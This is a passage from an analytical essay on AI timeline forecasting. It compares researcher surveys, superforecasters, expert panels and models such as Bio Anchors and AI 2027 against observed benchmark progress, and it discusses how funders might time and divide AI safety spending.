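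Asking panelists about one another had already caused confusion in 2025. FRI had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. If every panelist were certain that 23% of the others would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though nobody expected most of the panel to choose it. FRI changed its report in response, according to a comment on its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The 2026 question did ask for a probability, but still the probability that a group of experts will agree.

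### Guesses inside models

An elaborate model can make a guess look like a calculation, which is a risk for a planner who distrusts both groups and might prefer a model. In Bio Anchors, Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* lists this alongside her conservative and aggressive estimates of 2% and 45%. Cotra disclosed this range, but readers don't see it when somebody quotes only her best guess.

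titotal found a more serious example in AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025 with a set of supporting forecasts. One of its models predicted when AI would become a "superhuman coder" by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on steady exponential growth and about 40% on faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is

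4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it is at the start. AI that could manage only tasks lasting a few billionths of a second would reach any threshold for a superhuman coder within the same 45 months as AI that could already manage 15-minute tasks. The 45 months depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, and the original model included no uncertainty range for the 10%. titotal thought the forecasters had justified this choice poorly.

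The curve might still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, and the forecasters switched to another method once AI reached the threshold. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project acknowledged a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms and denied that they made the model bad. Its forecasters were also less certain than the scenario's title suggests. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would come before 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195.

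These examples are a reason to trust models less, but they don't make the surveys more accurate, since survey answers are guesses too. A guess hidden in a model can also make its date too late, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded about Cotra's forecast. titotal criticized one model and did not argue that the researchers' dates were right.

### A community that pays for its own forecasts

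In *Epistemics Part 1*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes effective altruists for often publishing their research in blogs, forums, podcasts and reports that foundations commission and publish themselves. These are easier for the public to read than journals, but independent experts have not reviewed them anonymously before publication. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the news site Transformer, similarly suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks, though neither criticism is an argument for any particular date.

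Open Philanthropy's forecasts are a clear example of the problem. Karnofsky used its reports to support his timelines while he was its co-chief executive, and he told his readers about that role. The outside reviewers included machine learning researchers for Bio Anchors and economists for a report on explosive growth, but two other reports in his summary had no outside review of their own. One extrapolated past economic growth and implied that growth would explode between 2043 and 2065. The other was a history of AI forecasts, which he used to argue that people exaggerate how overhyped AI had been.

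The surveys have had more scrutiny of this kind. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 one. However, the journal version appeared two years after the fieldwork, and peer reviewers can check how a team collected and analysed its answers but not whether AGI will arrive in 2047. The surveys are also less separate from the community than they look, because insiders choose the questions even though most of the respondents are outsiders. AI Impacts has ties to AI safety, and Grace writes that it has been easy to find funding for this kind of work.

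### Grace's defence of the survey method

In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, Grace answers the most common objections. One is that respondents were careless or confused. She replies that her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and reworded questions where necessary.

Critics also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. Grace agrees that they probably are, but thinks there are too few to affect the results much. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the highest answer, that it was a particular interest. Even people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. In 2022 she varied the organisations named on the invitation,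 including some well known in AI safety, and found no systematic effect on response rates, although this was not a careful experiment.

Some researchers may instead refuse because they dislike the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a quick way to explain why they declined. Of the 12 who did, two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as helping people who campaign to slow AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to measure the bias. Grace suggests paying some invitees much more than the usual $50 and checking whether their answers differ.

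Her defence is stronger for the answers about risk than for the dates. The comparison with less interested respondents shows that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure, but it does not rule out an effect on the forecast years. She also concedes much of the objection about framing. Asking the same question in two ways reveals the inconsistency but does not remove it, and she describes researchers' predictions as "inconsistent and unreliable". Their estimates differ so widely that most must be fairly far from the truth, though the average could still be good.

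Grace thinks trustworthy quantitative models are better than survey answers where they exist. Where they don't, she prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She treats the surveys as rough estimates that should often lead to urgent and more careful analysis, and doesn't recommend planning around their exact dates. Open Philanthropy did roughly this when it used the TOP100 survey as a check and then commissioned its own reports. If it made a mistake, it was in trusting those reports too much rather than in looking beyond the survey.

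### Karnofsky's reply to those who would wait

In 2021 Karnofsky considered a reader who finds the subject too wild to judge. The reader suspects that people who think they live in the most important century are deluding themselves, and that they are a small group of similar people telling one another a flattering story. He or she decides to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized the arguments and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky had felt most of these doubts himself and agreed that the group was insular, but he did not think anyone should wait.

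His main reason was that waiting could do harm. He compared transformative AI to a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the evidence is available but institutions are not used to acting on it. He also imagined that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that nobody had yet founded climate science. In that case, he argued, waiting decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea. The argument depends on AI having some chance of arriving early, which a sceptic might dispute. But the researchers' answers gave about a 20% chance by 2036, so someone who trusted only the surveys would still have had a reason to start acting.

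Karnofsky argued that writing down the whole hypothesis would attract corrections, just as writing down a model does. He cited Cunningham's Law, the saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. His hypothesis had survived the outside reviews, and he believed it more strongly afterwards. Its survival is weak evidence if the best critics found it too silly to read. He acknowledged this but said such critics would be more likely to engage if the idea became better known.

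Publishing a forecast can bring in outside criticism that an insular community lacks, but its errors may spread before the criticism arrives. This is roughly what happened with AI 2027. The critic titotal had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but examined the code in spare time because the scenario kept spreading. The authors then corrected some of their mistakes. By that time almost a million people had visited their website, and most of them probably never saw the critique.

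Finally, Karnofsky objected to demanding consensus as a general rule. At GiveWell he had heard that insisting on randomized trials for every charity would exclude some of the best opportunities. Similarly, he argued, someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a new danger, and he doubted that any new idea could become accepted if everyone waited. He was willing to risk some self-delusion to avoid this. But the rule would block false early warnings as well as true ones, so whether it is a bad rule depends on how common false warnings are and how much harm comes from acting on them. He did not estimate either.

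Karnofsky's reply works against the view that funders should do nothing until experts agree, but it doesn't address the view that they should act now and plan with the researchers' dates. He had no need to address that second view in 2021, because his own median was the same as the survey's. The disagreement over dates has become more important since then, even among people already convinced that AI is dangerous. At the 2026 summit, leaders who put the 50% year at 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less.

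## How each kind of forecast has fared so far

Most of the disputed dates for HLMI, AGI or transformative AI are still in the future, so nobody can say yet which source was right. A few low-probability dates have passed. In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive, but events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten. The same people also made smaller predictions about particular tasks, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and the growth of computation. These are more useful for judging accuracy because the dates for many of them have passed.

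### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

In each survey from 2016 to 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out within a year if it chose to. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what AI could do by June 2023. These are ten of the tasks, with the median year for a 50% chance:

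| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When AI managed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
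| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best players at *StarCraft* | 2020 | 2025 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as people | 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander's grades are now more than three years old, and AI may since have managed some of the tasks he marked as unmet.

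The Python task shows how rough this kind of scoring is. Alexander gives 2025 as the researchers' date in the 2022 survey, while 80,000 Hours gives about 2027, falling to 2025 in the 2023 survey, probably because Alexander used the median answer and 80,000 Hours relied on a chart of averaged curves. Alexander says AI succeeded in 2021, while 80,000 Hours says perhaps 2023 and definitely by 2024. The full question asked for concise, readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of the algorithm at work, so people can reasonably disagree about which system qualified first. Whichever of these dates are used, the researchers expected AI to succeed later than it did.

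One task arriving before its 50% date is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too late, since about half of all tasks should arrive early. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. If each task had a 50% chance of arriving by its date and the tasks were independent, all nine would arrive early only once in 512 times (2⁹).

Among the tasks in the 2016 answers, Alexander counted six that the researchers had expected too early and six too late. Their worst error was an overly optimistic 90% chance that AI would win at *Angry Birds* by 2022.

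Levermore (2023) scored the same survey that February and also found the researchers fairly accurate. He used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and AI had managed ten. When he made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter, it worsened to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

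However, someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21, because 10 of the 32 tasks were achieved (0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21). The researchers deserve credit for roughly predicting the total, which nobody knew in 2016, but their answers about individual tasks added little. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to them, because he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents had given instead of fitting a curve, and he could count only achievements that companies had made public.

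### Why the 2022 answers did worse

By June 2023, AI had managed nine of the tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents expected and none later. This count exaggerates the pattern because every median date in the survey was 2024 or later, so no task could have been late yet.

How early the tasks were completed is better evidence of the forecasts' accuracy. According to Alexander, researchers had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being completed as early as they were. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks should be completed that early. Eight or more would be completed that early only about 1% of the time, assuming the tasks were independent.

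The nine early arrivals were not independent and amount to a few large errors. ChatGPT accounted for five of them three months after the survey closed, and respondents had put those five between four and ten years away. Another three, including poker and Python, had happened before the survey began. Respondents may have missed the news or assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do. Alexander could also have counted two more, since he marked speech transcription and reconstructing a scene from video as met when grading the 2016 answers but not the 2022 ones.

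Similar people had done much better six years earlier. Alexander suspects that both groups had the habit that worried Muehlhauser, of naming a number of years that sounds reasonable when asked. Five to ten years was about right for a moderately hard task in 2016, but by 2022 many such tasks were only months away. Alexander tested the idea by checking how far the predicted dates had moved between the surveys. If researchers always named the same number of years, the dates would have moved six years later, whereas they would not have changed if researchers had stuck to their original forecasts. The median task's date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

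The researchers had also become less accurate at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Researchers revised their answers after ChatGPT. In 2023 they gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. About 14 months had passed between the surveys, so the average remaining wait fell by roughly two years.

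### Tournament forecasts and what happened

Forecasters also underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, ran contests to forecast benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, reports that progress in 2021 far exceeded expectations on both MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, the test of academic subjects. Forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and experts were even further off.

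The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced the opposite ranking. By 2025, organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
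| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result alone does not discredit the superforecasters, because events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. The four outcomes together are harder to attribute to chance. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Those figures make the outcomes look too unlikely, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all four, but the experts' probabilities fit the outcome better on every question. A planner who preferred the tournament's superforecasters to its experts on AI therefore chose the less accurate group.

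Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made them more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on a technology that did not fall short of expectations.

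Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Both rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either. This result gives some support to Todd's preference for reasoning from trends, though it covers only about three years.

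The superforecasters also predicted how fast the computation used in training would grow, and 80,000 Hours reports that these predictions soon proved wrong. Hadshar shows how much such inputs can affect timelines. When FRI put some of the superforecasters' forecasts into Cotra's model and kept her estimate of the computation needed, the median date for transformative AI became about 2080. The chance that a developer could afford enough computation by 2030 fell to 3%, from about 8% on Cotra's inputs, which had themselves assumed slower progress than occurred.

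As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts widened by 35%. The superforecasters' growing agreement is weak evidence that their dates are reliable, because they underestimated AI the most on the questions that organisers have since scored.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

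Some superforecasters in the tournament argued that Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI. But *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), which examined forecasts that Open Philanthropy had commissioned, cites an earlier review of 64 settled AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias.

Alexander describes another check, in which Vasco Grilo compared forecasts by Metaculus users with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points across 1,373 yes-or-no questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The lead was about 30% smaller on AI, possibly because those questions were harder.

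In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the 80% time horizon, the measure of task length that AI 2027 had extrapolated. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

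The median expert now looks too cautious, as the tournament's experts had been, though the forecast runs to the end of 2026 and progress could stall before then. The panel's longer forecast also looks cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, which would take fewer than one and a half further doublings from the Mythos result. The latest update alone had more than doubled the record. The superforecasters said 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress.

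### How people predicted 2025

Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, examined whether people who expect AGI soon also make better short-range forecasts, which none of the results above tested. AI Digest, an online publication, had asked readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and the 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so the sample was far closer to the AI safety community than to the researchers in Grace's surveys.

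| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
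| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with a large miss only on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Many respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the answer, which is about right, but for revenue only 58% did.

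Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but OpenAI's threshold also covered substantial help for people with only basic training.

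People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On a leaderboard where scores ran from around −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still put HLMI decades away if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. How well benchmarks measure that progress is a central disagreement between Lifland, whose median for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for dates several decades off.

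The comparison cannot show that the researchers' later dates were right, because hardly anyone in the sample held them. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the later group gave dates between 2030 and 2040. The survey mainly compared people who expected HLMI very soon with people who expected it fairly soon.

### Forecasts that came too early

80,000 Hours thought that AI company leaders had been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, but still too optimistic. It interpreted their January 2025 statements as implying a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and less than three months of that year remain. If AGI does not arrive by the end of it, that will count only slightly against them, since events given a 25% chance should fail to happen three times in four. Repeated misses would count more, as they do for researchers.

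One of the Metaculus users' former median dates for their easier question has also passed. Levermore found that AI had advanced more slowly in games and robotics than the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected. It advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding.

The 2025 survey also shows how a dramatic result can lead forecasters to overestimate progress. OpenAI announced its o3 model while respondents were still answering, and the best known score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer made the same mistake in May 2025. He expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by December and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, but the result was 40.7%.

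### What benchmark surprises imply for AGI dates

Researchers, superforecasters and expert panels have underestimated recent progress on benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it. Whether their AGI dates are also too late depends on how closely progress on benchmarks tracks progress toward AGI.

Errors in the task forecasts may be closely connected to errors in the HLMI forecasts, because HLMI means doing every task, and people who misjudged the tasks they knew best probably misjudged the rest. Researchers' revisions fit this argument. In 2022 they put HLMI about 37 years away, and a year later about 24, a cut of more than a third. If they revised a task forecast by the average amount, a task they had put five years away in 2022 was less than three years away by October 2023. They seem to have shortened the long and short waits by roughly similar proportions. However, they may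 have overreacted to ChatGPT, as some respondents did to o3.

Against this, HLMI arrives only when AI has mastered the last task. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the years in which AI masters each of *n* tasks,

HLMI year = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

Learning to write essays five years sooner than expected would bring the HLMI date forward only if essay writing was going to be the last obstacle. Physical work may take longer. In 2023 researchers thought it would be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and mathematics test scores are not direct evidence about that. Unexpected benchmark results matter more for a narrower milestone, such as automating AI research, because benchmarks test many of the skills it needs.

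Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do even in software and research. RE-Bench's problems are clearly defined, give quick feedback and rarely require work on several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A system can beat the human baseline on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has observed that models become more impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but that their usefulness grows only at the slower pace predicted by those who expect it late.

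Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey largely supported the view that AI was becoming impressive without becoming useful, except on revenue. That view implies disappointing sales, but respondents underestimated revenue more than anything else in the survey, even though they expected faster progress than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even a respondent who knew this and expected sales to triple, at the upper end of the growth rates people used, would have forecast $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

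Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful for something, but it is weaker evidence that AI can replace whole jobs, because a company can sell a lot of software that makes its customers somewhat faster while they still do most of the work. The result therefore counts against the claim that AI's usefulness is lagging, but it does not show how far AI still is from HLMI.

Planners who accept that the researchers' forecasts were too late still have to decide how far to correct them. Alexander warned in 2023 against correcting them, because people usually notice only the biases that favour their own side. He thought planners should accept the forecasts' broad range, which then put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away, and allow for large errors in both directions. His warning applies best to a bias that is only suspected. By 2025 the tournament had measured errors on four AI benchmarks,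 all in the same direction, which gave planners more reason to adjust. But if many researchers were giving a habitual number of years, the HLMI date contains little information, which is a reason to widen the range as well as move it earlier.

The tournament's next set of questions, which resolve in 2030, should provide more direct evidence. They cover whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.

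## Whether the median date should decide grants and careers

Even if the researchers' median date were ten years earlier, a planner might still fund the same projects. To choose between projects, the planner needs the probability that AI will come early and an estimate of how much each project would achieve if AI came early or late, neither of which can be worked out from the median.

In an example with invented numbers, a foundation can afford one of two projects. Project A prepares for early AI and is worth 10 units of good if AI arrives within 15 years, and nothing otherwise. Project B takes longer to produce results and is worth 3 units if AI arrives after those 15 years, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives within 15 years, the expected value is 10*p* for project A and 3(1 − *p*) for project B.

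| Chance of arrival within 15 years | Project A | Project B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | B |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.25 | A |

The two projects are equally good when 10*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 3/13, or about 23%. Two forecasters in 2026 could both have a median of 2060, while one puts the chance of arrival by 2041 at 20% and the other puts it at 25%. The first should choose project B, and the second should choose the other project. A third forecaster with a median of 2050 and a 20% chance by 2041 should also choose project B.

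Real forecasts fall on both sides of this break-even point. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave HLMI an almost 50% chance by 2041, which clearly favours project A. The 2023 survey gave full automation of labour only a little over 10% by then, which favours B. The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied about 24%, so a foundation that trusted the panel would be nearly indifferent between the two projects. A forecast just above Karnofsky's 10% minimum would favour B.

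The choice is just as sensitive to the value of each project. The break-even would rise to 37.5% if project A were worth 5 units instead of 10, and fall to 13% if it were worth 20. A twofold error in one guessed value can therefore matter more than a disagreement between forecasters.

However, choosing the wrong project near the break-even point loses little value. At a 20% probability of early arrival, a foundation that wrongly chose project A would lose 0.4 units out of 2.4. A foundation can also divide its money, which makes sense if each project has diminishing returns. If a project's value grows with the square root of its funding, half the budget achieves about 71% of the full value. The best share for project A is then 41% at a 20% probability and 55% at 25%, so a foundation that raised its estimate from 20% to 25% would move about a seventh of its budget instead of all of it. A person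 choosing a career can't divide their time as easily.

### Why early scenarios might deserve extra weight

The 10 and the 3 in the example are claims about leverage, or how much a given grant or year of work changes the outcome if AI arrives at a given time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on AI strategy, sets out the usual argument that leverage is higher when AI arrives early. On this argument, fewer people will have worked on the danger by then. The danger is also greater, because early AI would probably improve faster once it could do its own research, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

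An extra person-year is a larger share of a field's total work when the field has less time. A field that starts with 1,000 people and grows by 20% a year puts in about 7,400 person-years over five years and about 187,000 over 20, so one more person-year is a share about 25 times larger over five years. But a larger share of the work need not mean a larger effect. If the problem needs 50,000 person-years, a field with time for only 7,400 will still fall far short with one more.

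A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gave further reasons for most people to concentrate on early AI. It is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one, and work aimed at early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. The commenter also put a 50% chance on AI doing all AI research and development within five years, so the recommendation rested on likelihood as well as leverage.

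Late arrival also has advantages. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year in the past, and if it keeps growing for 20 years, it will be able to attempt far more than it can today and will understand the problem better. But governments and other funders may also have taken up the work by then, leaving less for any one donor to add.

Forethought also argues that preventing a disaster is worth more if the future it saves is likely to be good:

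benefit = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Two of its contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the value of the future in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group does not seize almost all power, that civilization avoids other catastrophes, that enough people with good values have influence, and that they avoid serious mistakes in working out and bargaining over what they want. Mia's estimate for 2027 was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21.

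| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's last figure seems to be a slip, since her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16. By the published estimates, someone should aim at 2027 instead of 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more (Mia) or 54% more (Will) in the earlier scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition.

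It is less convinced that funders do. A donor would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, whereas a slower transition might let donors pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for about 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover on that timeline.

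These results depend heavily on political assumptions. The 2045 scenario scores badly mainly because Mia and Will expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. They call many of the inputs "illegible guesses" and say that on another day they might easily have rated 2027 highest. They agree on which scenario is best, but their estimates for the same scenario differ by a factor of three to five. The equation is more useful than the numbers because a planner who disagrees about China can change that factor and keep the rest.

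### Ord's case for patience

Toby Ord had considered the timing of such work in a 2014 essay on reducing existential risk. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people cannot see a distant danger clearly. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may learn that another risk was more urgent, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Work done later, with better information, is more likely to address a problem that needs it.

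Ord thought that some kinds of work should nevertheless come early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. People who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruitment compounds, so an hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people near the deadline does little to speed it up.

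He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an hour spent on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building the movement to accumulating money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

This timetable depended on survey medians. Ord cited 2040 for all respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2050 for the TOP100 group, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But the TOP100 group's median year for a 10% chance of AI was 2024, only ten years after he wrote. One commenter suggested that AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, with most safety research happening after the first 20. In that case, a person who started immediately would contribute a much larger share of the total research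 if AI came early. Ord did allow for some early research, to test whether the risk was credible and to earn academic respect for the subject.

The tension between growth and early arrival can be put in one line. If a movement's resources grow by a fraction *g* in a year and *h* is the chance that AI arrives during that year, waiting a year multiplies the resources it can expect to use in time by

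(1 + g) × (1 − h).

With 15% growth and a 5% chance of arrival, this is 1.09, so waiting is better than spending now. If the chance of arrival is 15%, it falls to 0.98, and spending now is better. The comparison leaves out diminishing returns, which give a funder a reason to spread its spending over several years even when the figure is above 1.

### How fast a funder should spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model that includes diminishing returns. They imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year it can spend on research, which covers technical knowledge and trained researchers, or on influence over the people building AI. Whatever it keeps earns a return. The funder chooses the schedule that maximizes

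U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time *t*, Q(t) is the chance that things go well if it does, and *d* is a discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Q(t) rises with the funder's accumulated research and influence along an S-shaped curve, so a little more preparation achieves a lot when the funder is partly prepared, but almost nothing when the funder is far from ready or already well prepared. The formula uses the whole distribution of arrival dates, not only its median.

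Their main inputs were Cook's best guesses:

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money for AI risk in 2022 | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Initial yearly growth of unspent money | 20% | 5–40% |
| Eventual yearly growth of unspent money | 8.5% | 3–15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Extra research progress from doubling the spending | 23% | 7–52% |
| Extra influence gained from doubling the spending | 15% | 7–41% |
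| Time for influence to lose half its value | 2.8 years | 0.2–4.6 years |

They combined three levels of difficulty with three forecasts. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The short forecast gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030. The medium one gave 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the long one 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2075. The model then recommended these average yearly spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money:

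| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Every rate in the table is higher, so on these inputs a funder could have known to spend faster without settling whether the median was 2030 or 2050, though it needed the forecast to decide how much faster.

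The date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder with decades to prepare can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the success curve, but a funder with eight years has to start spending right away. The gain from following the best schedule also depends on the difficulty and the date. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, that schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in relative terms when difficulty was medium and the median date was 2030, but by less than 2% when the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

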